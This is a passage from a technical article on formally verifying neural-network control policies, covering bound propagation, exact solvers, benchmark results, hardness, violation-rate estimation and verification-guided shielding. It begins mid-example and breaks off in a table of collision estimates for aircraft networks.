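The rule is that left must outscore right for every $x$. Over the whole box, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 4 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, so left scores between 1.5 and 15.5 and right between 0 and 12. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the rule. Subtracting the ranges after computing them separately doesn't help, because the lowest left score minus the highest right score is $1.5 - 12 = -10.5$, which is negative because the ranges overlap.

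It does help to subtract the last layer's weights first:

$$m = (3-2)h_1 + (1-2)h_2 + 1.5 = h_1 - h_2 + 1.5.$$

Both scores contain $2h_1 + h_2$, which cancels in the margin. Interval propagation now gives the margin a lower bound of $0 - 2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, which is much closer to a proof but not yet enough. If a verifier keeps halving the undecided pieces of the box, it needs eight pieces when it bounds the scores separately and only three when it bounds the margin. The saving can be much larger with more inputs. In the earlier five-input example, bounding the scores separately required about 4.1 million boxes, but the margin is 0.5 everywhere, so one pass over the whole box is enough.

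### Linear relaxation

Interval propagation still falls short here because it ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both depend on $x$. Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, as Neurify does, and substitutes them into the margin, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. For a ReLU whose input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the lines are

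$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

To find a lower limit on the margin, the verifier uses the lower line for $h_1$, which the margin adds, and the upper line for $h_2$, which it subtracts. The input of $h_2$ ranges from −6 to 2, so its upper line is $0.25x + 1$. Substituting gives

$$m \ge \alpha x - (0.25x + 1) + 1.5 = (\alpha - 0.25)x + 0.5.$$

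Every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, but not every limit proves the rule. With $\alpha = 0$ the limit falls to −0.5 at $x = 4$, and with $\alpha = 1$ it falls to −2.5 at $x = -4$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the $x$ cancels and the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere, which proves the rule without any cuts.

The α in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, refers to these slopes. The program improves them by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each slope in the direction that raises the limit.

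α,β-CROWN represents the output requirements as a matrix with one row per comparison. If the scores are listed in the order left, right, straight, the command to turn left is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The program multiplies this matrix by the last layer's weights before working back towards the inputs, so the shared terms cancel in every row. The command holds if every row's lower bound is positive.

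SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much linear relaxation can prove without splitting. Ladner and colleagues describe it as an intentionally minimal tool. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation once with fixed slopes and once with optimised ones. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing one property with one network. The best tools proved 139 of them, and SuperSimple proved 54 of those 139. The other 85 needed tighter bounds, splitting or an exact method.

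### Exact methods on the same network

Suppose the constant in the left score is 0.5 instead of 1.5. Left still wins everywhere, by at least 0.5, but the best relaxation now gives a lower bound of −0.5. To settle the question, a verifier has to consider whether the ReLUs are active or inactive.

Mixed-integer programming does this by adding a variable that can only be 0 or 1 for each undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input can be either negative or positive. For $h_2$, with the new variable $d_2$, the constraints are

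$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge x - 2, \quad h_2 \le 2d_2, \quad h_2 \le x - 2 + 6(1 - d_2).$$

If $d_2 = 0$, they force $h_2$ to be 0 and $x$ to be at most 2. If $d_2 = 1$, they force $h_2 = x - 2$ and $x \ge 2$. The numbers 2 and 6 come from the range of the ReLU's input, −6 to 2. The other ReLU gets its own variable, $d_1$, and the solver looks for the smallest value of $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$:

| $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Inputs covered | Smallest margin |
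|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

The minimum is 0.5, so the rule holds. Solvers rarely need to try every combination of the 0–1 variables. They first let these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. Here the result is −0.5, the same as the best relaxation gave. The solver then fixes one variable. With $d_2 = 0$ the margin is $h_1 + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. With $d_2 = 1$ it is $h_1 - x + 2.5$, which is at least 2.5 because $h_1$ is never below $x$. The margin is positive in both branches, so the solver doesn't need to fix $d_1$.

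Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, searches for a counterexample instead of a minimum. It looks for values with $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5 \le 0$ that satisfy the linear constraints, at first without requiring each ReLU output to match its input. It might try $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, but $h_2$ should be $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$, so it would have to repair the values. If repairs keep failing, Marabou splits the ReLU for $h_2$ into two cases. If $h_2$ is inactive, a counterexample would need $h_1 \le -0.5$, but ReLU outputs are never negative. If it is active, a counterexample would need $h_1 \le x - 2.5$, but $h_1$ is at least $x$. Both cases are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

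α,β-CROWN also splits ReLUs, but it bounds each case by linear relaxation on a graphics processor, many cases at a time. The β stands for weights that bring a case's condition, such as $x \ge 2$, into the bound. For smaller networks, Ladner and colleagues report, it can instead pass its limits on the hidden units to a mixed-integer solver.

### "Always" and "never"

A solver such as Marabou needs four queries to check a command over five advisories, but only one query, with four constraints, to check a prohibition. Mixed-integer solvers can check a command in a single run. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) did this in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* by adding 0–1 variables for the alternatives in the output requirement.

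For verifiers that bound each margin separately, the prohibition can be the harder of the two to prove. In the earlier example, with permitted scores of $x$ and $1 - x$ and a forbidden score of 0.4, such a verifier has to split the range of $x$ first. An exact solver doesn't, because it checks both conditions for a counterexample together, and $x \le 0.4$ and $x \ge 0.6$ can't both hold.

### Why no method is fast on every network

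Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete for general linear constraints on the outputs, but verifying a preference between two actions is just as hard. One can show this with 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause looks like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". No known method solves all such problems in less than exponential time.

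The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded as ReLU networks, which is useful for testing verifiers because the answers are known in advance. A similar encoding produces a preference between two actions. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$, which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each input $x_i$, two more ReLUs compute its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5)$. One action's score is the sum of the clause units and the distances, and the other action always scores 0.5.

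If some choice of values satisfies every clause, the sum is 0 there and the second action wins by 0.5. If no choice does, the sum is at least 1 everywhere, so the first action always wins by at least 0.5. Moving the inputs away from 0 and 1 can reduce the output of a violated clause's unit, but it increases the distance terms by at least as much. The first action therefore outscores the second everywhere exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. The construction needs only two actions and one hidden layer, and the margins of at least 0.5 show that the difficulty doesn't come from near-ties.

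A verifier that was both complete and fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This limit concerns the worst case; trained networks are often much easier to verify, but the result doesn't provide a way to tell in advance which ones are. It also means that a timeout is no evidence about whether the rule holds. Faster hardware also helps little in the worst case, because each extra split can double the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more splits.

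### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

The 3-SAT construction needs many inputs. With only a few, most combinations of ReLU states can't occur. One hidden layer with $n$ units and $d$ inputs has at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

possible combinations. For 50 units and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million, compared with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, if every combination were possible.

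Cutting the input box works well when there are few inputs, partly because a single cut narrows the ranges of many hidden units at once and can settle several ReLUs. In the example network, cutting at $x = 0$ makes both ReLUs inactive on the left half. An image classifier may have 3,072 inputs, so halving the range of one colour value in one pixel changes very little. Fixing the state of an influential ReLU usually helps more in that case.

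PyRAT, which came third in 2026, follows this pattern. It splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, and ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, another entry, splits inputs and ReLUs together.

Agate, an early prototype also in the competition, uses a method close to ProVe's. It combines interval propagation with input splitting, mostly on a graphics processor, but first merges the network and the property into one model. It proved 85 of the 139 provable ACAS Xu instances, each within a limit of about two minutes. SuperSimple, which computes better bounds but doesn't split the input, proved fewer. The best tools combine better bounds with splitting, and they proved all 139.

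### How the tools compare on control policies

In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare running times on ACAS Xu and on policies for CartPole, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (steering an aircraft back into formation). Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ on the control policies, where bound-propagation methods outperform exact solvers as the number of instances grows. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox that also uses linear relaxation, scale well on both.

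The ACAS Xu part of the comparison uses just the first of the ten properties, the only one that bounds an output instead of ranking actions, so it provides little evidence of how the tools handle rankings. The control benchmarks are more relevant because they check whether small amounts of sensor noise can change the chosen action. However, they still test small regions around given states, not broad behavioural rules.

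### Present limits

Amir, Schapira and Katz wrote in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that existing tools could not verify state-of-the-art industrial neural networks with millions of parameters. They worked on policies for computer networking partly because these tended to be of moderate size. A year later, Lazarus and Kochenderfer considered the deep Q-network used for Atari games too large to verify. Its layer sizes imply about 1.7 million parameters and 21,600 ReLUs. They instead trained networks that are easier to verify because their weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. The larger of these scored nearly as well as the original, with 156 points against 163 in Breakout, for example.

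Size alone is no longer such a barrier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. On the 24 regular-track benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%). Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 92%, and PyRAT solved 79%. The table shows the best result on some of these benchmarks.

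| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Image classifiers with short time limits | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

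The overall share of 94% depends heavily on the mix of instances. Almost a third of them, 1,080, use sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. The organisers of some benchmarks also removed easy cases, so the percentages don't give the chance of verifying a typical network. The best tool solved 63% of a set of 60 instances chosen to include very hard ones.

Verifiers can handle a network with tens of millions of parameters when only five inputs vary, each within a small range, as with the image generators. The number of ReLUs that stay undecided over the input set matters more than the total number of parameters. Broad rules of conduct are therefore harder to verify, because a wide input box leaves more ReLUs undecided. The benchmark closest to such rules, on safety certificates, requires a property to hold over the entire state space of a control task. Three tools solved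 all 12 of its instances, but the networks are tiny and have at most six inputs.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to verify. Their attention mechanism computes weights with a softmax and multiplies them by other values that depend on the same input. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so the exact encodings above don't apply directly. Linear relaxation can still bound such operations above and below with linear functions, and α,β-CROWN can also split them into cases.

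The competition's two vision transformers are very small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The property to verify is that the predicted class stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved across the whole regular track, at least 91 of them from other benchmarks, so it must have solved at least 82 of the 200 transformer instances.

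A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the possible next one, so "never rank this token first" is a prohibition like any other. Checking a single prompt doesn't require a verifier, only running the model and looking at the scores. Covering a set of prompts is difficult, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. The softmaxes inside the attention layers are also an obstacle. The final softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, is not, because it preserves their order.

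Neither the survey nor the 2026 competition report describes a proof about the order of a language model's next-token scores. Marzari and colleagues list transformer policies as an open problem, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint that works towards verifying large GPT models. The competition's sentence classifiers come closest, but they are separate networks with 128 hidden units that sort sentences into two classes. A language model first turns each sentence and its generated paraphrases into lists of numbers. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing those lists. A new paraphrase may fall outside that box, where the proof doesn't apply.

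### Rounding errors and small margins

The calculations above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Adding 100 million to every score should leave the ranking unchanged, but in the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so scores of 2 and 1 would both become 100,000,000 and tie. Even between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so the format cannot represent a smaller lead.

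The order of the calculations matters too, because a verifier may subtract the weights before computing the margin, while the deployed network computes two rounded scores and then compares them. If each score can be off by up to $e$, the margin can be off by up to $2e$, so a cautious query has to require a lead of at least $2e$. The verifier's own rounding can also turn a slightly negative limit into a positive one, unless it rounds its limits outwards as ReluVal does. PyRAT also guards against rounding errors on ordinary processors, but its description includes no such claim for graphics processors.

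The competition checks counterexamples on a fixed reference system, which makes its verdicts reproducible. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference system also rounds, and another machine might rank the actions differently. A proof can also be wrong because the verifier contains an ordinary programming error. One benchmark therefore includes hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, which can expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

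## How much of the input set breaks the rule?

We learn little from a single counterexample to a broad rule, because nearly every trained network breaks such a rule somewhere. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and report that none they analysed was safe on every input. The five best agents on the simpler task, Particle World, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found an unsafe input for each. The paper also reports collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for the same agents. If those are shares of episodes, each agent would get through 100 trials without a collision more often than not.

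If five agents all get the same verdict, it doesn't help a designer choose between them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to measure how much of the input set breaks a rule instead of only checking whether any of it does.

### Proved, violated and undecided

The violation rate is the share of the input set's volume on which the rule fails:

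$$v = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in \mathcal{X} : \text{the rule fails at } x\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{X})}.$$

The safe rate is the share of the input set on which the rule holds, $1 - v$, where $v$ is the violation rate. A verifier that splits the input box rarely finds either rate exactly, because it usually leaves some smaller boxes undecided. The true violation rate lies between the share proven to violate the rule and the sum of that share and the undecided share.

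Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. Turning left always scores 1.6, turning right scores $x + y$, and the rule is that left must outscore right. The rule fails in the corner where $x + y \ge 1.6$. This corner is a triangle with two sides of length 0.4, so its area is 0.08 and the violation rate is 8%. A verifier that cuts the square into equal cells and compares the score ranges in each cell gets these results:

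| Cells | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 81.3% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% and 18.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 84.4% | 4.7% | 10.9% | 4.7% and 15.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 89.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.9% and 10.9% |
| 32 × 32 | 91.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 6.4% and 8.9% |

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues described the safe rate as the complement of the violation rate, although their violation rate leaves out undecided boxes. The complement therefore counts those boxes as safe. On the 8 × 8 grid it is 95.3%, but the verifier has proved the rule on only 84.4% of the square.

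In their 2020 preprint, Corsi and colleagues averaged the violation rates for tasks with several rules. An average of 2% could mean that each of three rules is broken on 2% of its input set, or that one is broken on 6% and the other two never are.

### Volume is not time

The 2021 paper claims that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Its evidence is the CartPole comparison, in which the agent rarely encountered the violating inputs. That supports the claim for one agent on one task, but the claim doesn't hold in general.

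The simplified robot must turn left when an obstacle on the right is within 0.07. The other three distances range from 0.07 to 1, where 1 stands for a metre or more. Suppose the robot breaks the rule only when all three exceed 0.75. These inputs make up $(0.25/0.93)^3$, or 1.9%, of the rule's input box. But when the robot drives along a wall in a large room, the other three readings are all 1, so it breaks the rule every time. If 30% of the decisions covered by the rule happen in such places, the robot breaks the rule 30% of the time it applies.

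The claim also fails logically. If a region's share of the volume were always an upper limit on the agent's share of time there, the limit would apply to the compliant region too. An agent with a violation rate of 2% would spend at most 2% of its time in the violating region and at most 98% in the compliant one. Since the two shares of time add up to 100%, they would have to be exactly 2% and 98%, and a region's share of the volume would always equal the agent's share of time there.

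There are still two reasons to expect violation rates to be higher than the frequency of violations in use. Training mostly corrects behaviour in situations the agent often meets. An input box also contains many combinations that never occur, such as eleven laser readings that jump between near and far in a way no room could produce. But a designer can't rely on violation rates being higher for a particular agent.

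Corsi and colleagues were more careful in the 2020 preprint. They wrote that the rates don't measure the true probability of a violation, because some states are more likely than others, and that a rate is usually "an upper or lower bound". Marzari and colleagues also interpret the violation rate as a probability, which is correct if the inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the box, but a moving robot doesn't receive its inputs that way. Even the true frequency of violations would not be a collision rate, which has to be measured separately.

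### The effect of scaling and the chosen box

Changing an input from metres to centimetres doesn't affect the violation rate, because it stretches the violating region and the whole box equally, but a nonlinear change of scale does. Suppose a rule covers distances from 0.01 to 1 metre and the agent breaks it below 0.1 metres. If the network receives the distance itself, the violation rate is 9.1%. If it receives the logarithm of the distance, the rate is 50%, even though the agent makes the same choice at every distance, because the range from 0.01 to 0.1 is as long as the range from 0.1 to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

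Limits of the box other than the one for "close" also affect the violation rate. In the wall example, if the other directions count as free only above 0.75, rather than above 0.07, the same robot's violation rate rises from 1.9% to 100%. Violation rates are therefore useful for comparing agents only if the rule, the box and the scaling are the same.

### Why counting is harder than finding

Deciding whether a network breaks a rule anywhere is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete ("sharp-P-complete"), meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. They assume that inputs have a limited number of decimal places so that the count is finite. Their proof uses the Reluplex paper's encoding of 3-SAT, which turns each satisfying assignment of true and false values into exactly one violating input.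 A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions to 3-SAT problems.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause in a logical problem has two entries instead of three, a computer can quickly find values that satisfy them all, but nobody knows a fast way to count all the solutions.

An exact count has to account for every part of the box, whereas a search for a counterexample can stop once it finds one. The exact method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses a verifier to check whether any input in a box breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. If the box contains both kinds of input, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. This took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on similar networks with five inputs.

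### Random sampling

If an approximate rate is enough, the simplest method is to draw random inputs from the box and count how many break the rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples needed for the estimate to be within $e$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For one percentage point and 99% confidence, it is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2} = \frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 26{,}500.$$

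The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula, so 26,500 samples are enough whether the network has two inputs or two thousand. A network of the size used in these experiments can process them in well under a second.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because sampling allows a fixed error of one percentage point. That error is small compared with a rate of 20%, but a thousand times larger than a rate of 0.001%. Estimating every rate to within a constant factor is much harder, because it requires distinguishing a rate of zero from a tiny positive one.

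Sampling cannot prove that the untested inputs obey the rule. If none of 26,500 samples breaks the rule, the violation rate is below about 0.017% with 99% confidence, but it may not be zero. In a 2024 paper on robot safety, Marzari and colleagues warn that sampling methods can miss very small violation rates and so may be unsuitable for some safety-critical robots.

Random sampling quickly becomes unreliable when a violation depends on several inputs. In the invented network, the narrow spike occupies 0.57% of a single input's range. A regular grid of 71 points missed it, but 1,000 random points would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. If the violation required three inputs to lie in equally narrow ranges at once, it would fill about two ten-millionths of the box, and 26,500 random samples would miss it 99.5% of the time.

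Sampling also lets a designer draw inputs from the agent's own runs instead of uniformly, and so estimate how often the agent breaks the rule in use. Successive states in a run are similar, so the formula applies only to samples taken far enough apart to be independent, such as one per run. The estimate also depends on how closely the test runs resemble real use.

### Sampling inside each box

The 2020 preprint instead estimated the range of each score by sampling inside each box. In its example where Neurify's bounds were more than a thousand times too wide, 20 samples gave a range 0.0063 wide and ten million gave a range 0.0091 wide, so the smaller sample missed almost a third of the variation.

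Ranges that are too narrow, unlike bounds that are too wide, can make the program accept a box that contains violations. But Corsi and colleagues report that on three ACAS properties the sampled version computed safe rates within 1% of Neurify's, in much less time.

Twenty samples still guarantee little about any single box. If a fifth of a box breaks the rule, the chance that all 20 samples miss it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. A program that tests thousands of boxes would make this mistake often.

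In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into ε-ProVe, a method with a stated error. It adds an output for the margin and samples 3,500 points in each box. It marks the box safe if all the points obey the rule and unsafe if they all break it. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the process on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. If more than 0.5% of a box breaks the rule, the chance that all 3,500 samples miss the part that does is at most $0.995^{3500}$, or about 1 in 40 million. Marzari and colleagues therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each box marked safe breaks the rule.

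The published formula for the sample size counts only the boxes that the method returns. It should count every box tested, because each test is another chance to accept a bad box. With 3,500 samples, the 99.9% confidence holds for up to about 40,000 tests.

The paper's theorem about how much of the safe region the method finds doesn't cover most of the experiments. It requires $\varepsilon^d > 1 - R$, where $\varepsilon$ is the minimum width of a box, $d$ is the number of inputs and $R$ is the guaranteed safe share, here 99.5%. With five inputs, $\varepsilon$ must exceed 0.35. The theorem gives a useful limit only if the safe region consists of boxes at least three times as wide as $\varepsilon$. Those boxes would have to be more than 1 wide, so they can't fit when each input runs from 0 to 1.

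The measured coverage was still good. For a robot with 22 inputs and a rule about an obstacle, ε-ProVe took about a minute to find 545 boxes covering 64.7% of the rule's input set. The safe rate, estimated from a million random samples, was 67.6%.

### An interval for the violation rate

CountingProVe, the approximate method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, computes a lower bound on the violation rate. It samples violating inputs and cuts the input box so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After $s$ cuts, it multiplies the violating volume in that box by $2^s$.

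Each violating input survives $s$ random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, wherever the cuts are. The multiplied volume is therefore correct on average, although a single run can be far off. To get a lower limit, CountingProVe divides each result by $2^\beta$ and keeps the smallest of $t$ runs. Each divided result exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, so all $t$ exceed it with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, this bound is $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%.

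Applying the same procedure to compliant inputs gives a lower limit on the safe rate, and therefore an upper limit on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence in the resulting interval. But either limit can be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that both are correct is 98.4%.

On a network with two inputs and an exact violation rate of 20.78%, CountingProVe returned an interval from 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes, while the exact count took 234 minutes. On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate of property 2 between 0.45% and 5.01%. In the later ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues report that a million random samples gave an estimate of 0.75% for the same network and property in 0.6 seconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, that estimate is accurate to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. Plain sampling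 is the better method for a rate of this size.

CountingProVe doesn't solve the problem of tiny violation rates either. If its samples contain no violating inputs, it cuts the box at random. A single run that ends in a fully compliant box then reduces the lower limit to 0, which is correct but uninformative.

### Mapping where the rule fails

Designers who want to retrain an agent on the inputs where it breaks the rule, or to override it there, need to know which inputs those are, and a violation rate doesn't show this. ε-ProVe maps the violating region, but it works by repeatedly halving the input set, which can create thousands of small boxes.

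Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present RF-ProVe, which aims for fewer and larger boxes. It labels random inputs by whether they belong to the region to be mapped, then trains a set of decision trees on them. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is the front distance below 0.3?", so the inputs that reach the end of one branch form a box. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only inputs with the wanted label and checks them with fresh samples. The number of samples is

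$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

If all the sampled points have the wanted label, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ at least a share $R$ of the box belongs to the region. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$, this takes 1,379 samples.

RF-ProVe skips the fresh samples if the box already contains enough training inputs. This weakens the guarantee, because training the tree fitted the box around those inputs to exclude the others.

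*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, produces proofs, using linear relaxation. In the earlier example with $x$ between −4 and 4, setting the slope $\alpha$ to 0 gave a lower limit of $0.5 - 0.25x$ on the margin. This limit is negative for some $x$, so it doesn't prove the rule on the whole box. But it is positive for every $x$ below 2, which proves the rule on three quarters of the box.

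With more inputs, such a region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. PREMAP adjusts the slopes to make the proved volume as large as possible, splits the box where this should gain the most, and collects the polytopes. Every input in these polytopes is guaranteed to belong to the wanted region. An upper limit on the margin similarly gives an outer map that is guaranteed to contain the whole region. PREMAP can therefore prove statements such as "the rule holds on at least 90% of this box". It uses samples to guide the splitting, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

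In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the maps of the violating region that these methods produce. Coverage is the share of the region that the map includes, and error is the share of the map that lies outside the region. VCAS is a collision-avoidance task, and the other three are the control tasks from the survey's speed comparison.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
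| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
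| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

These methods can stop once they reach a requested coverage, which probably explains why so many coverage values lie just above 75% or 90%. The times are therefore more informative than the coverage. Leaving the last tenth of the region uncovered reduced the time on VCAS from almost two hours to 13 seconds, even with full proofs. Accepting a small error usually saved more time, though RF-ProVe was not much faster than PREMAP on LunarLander and was slower than ε-ProVe on two tasks.

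A map with 75% coverage leaves out a quarter of the violating region. That may be enough to find weak spots for retraining, but not to decide when to trust the agent. For that decision, a designer should map the inputs where the rule provably holds and treat everything else as potentially unsafe.

### Looking up violations at run time

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues proposed storing the violating boxes and checking at every step whether the current input lies in one of them. Their robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move a joint by 2 degrees, and searching the whole list took less time than that. But at a violation rate of about 12%, the search would take about 1.02 seconds, which is too long for smooth operation. The boxes come from repeated halving, so a program could find the right box faster by following the halvings instead of searching the whole list. For a guarantee, the list would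 also have to include the undecided boxes.

But a rule about a single decision doesn't need such a list. Once the network has chosen an action, a program can check whether the current input meets the rule's condition and whether the rule forbids that action. This takes a few comparisons, no matter how often the network breaks the rule.

A map is more useful when the check itself is expensive. A shield is a separate program that checks every action against a specification and replaces the action if necessary. The specification can concern a sequence of steps, which takes more work to check. Corsi and colleagues found that a shield prevented all collisions in Particle World but increased the computing time of an episode 31 to 40 times, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Their 2024 method, verification-guided shielding, turns the shield on only where the agent might need it:

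1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that it marks safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou tries to prove that each box marked safe really is safe. A box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per agent in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.
4. A solver can simplify the description of these boxes into a shorter logical formula.
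5. While the agent runs, the shield is active only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

Merging can add safe inputs to the unsafe boxes but never removes unsafe ones, so the shield may run more often than necessary but never less often. The table gives the range over five agents for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the shield active | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
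| Computing time with the shield always on | 31.1–40.0× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Computing time with the guided shield | 13.1–21.5× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

In Particle World, the guided shield was still active three to eight times as often as the full shield had to change an action. Proving the boxes safe took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent, but this happens only once, before deployment.

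The largest saving, 71.1%, comes with a weaker guarantee. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for Mapless Navigation to save time, so those agents run without a shield in boxes marked safe by sampling alone. They also left the simplified formulas out of the system they measured because evaluating them was slightly slower than checking the boxes.

The Mapless Navigation agents differed in how often they needed the shield. Three entered unsafe boxes in fewer than 4% of their steps, and the other two in more than half. Corsi and colleagues note that a larger unsafe region doesn't necessarily lead to more interventions, because these depend on where the agent goes.

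## Do agents that obey such rules fail less often?

A low violation rate makes an agent safer only if agents with lower rates also fail less often. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues tested this on aircraft networks that earned the same reward but obeyed two rules to very different degrees.

### Six networks with equal rewards

The task came from Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. Corsi and colleagues trained many networks with Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning. They picked six that earned similar rewards, with violation rates ranging from about 50% to 4.8%. The two rules, one for each side, forbid turning towards a close intruder. For comparison, they added a network that met all fifteen standard ACAS properties.

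| Network | Violation rate on the two rules | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| acas_og (meets all 15 properties) | not reported | 0.56% |

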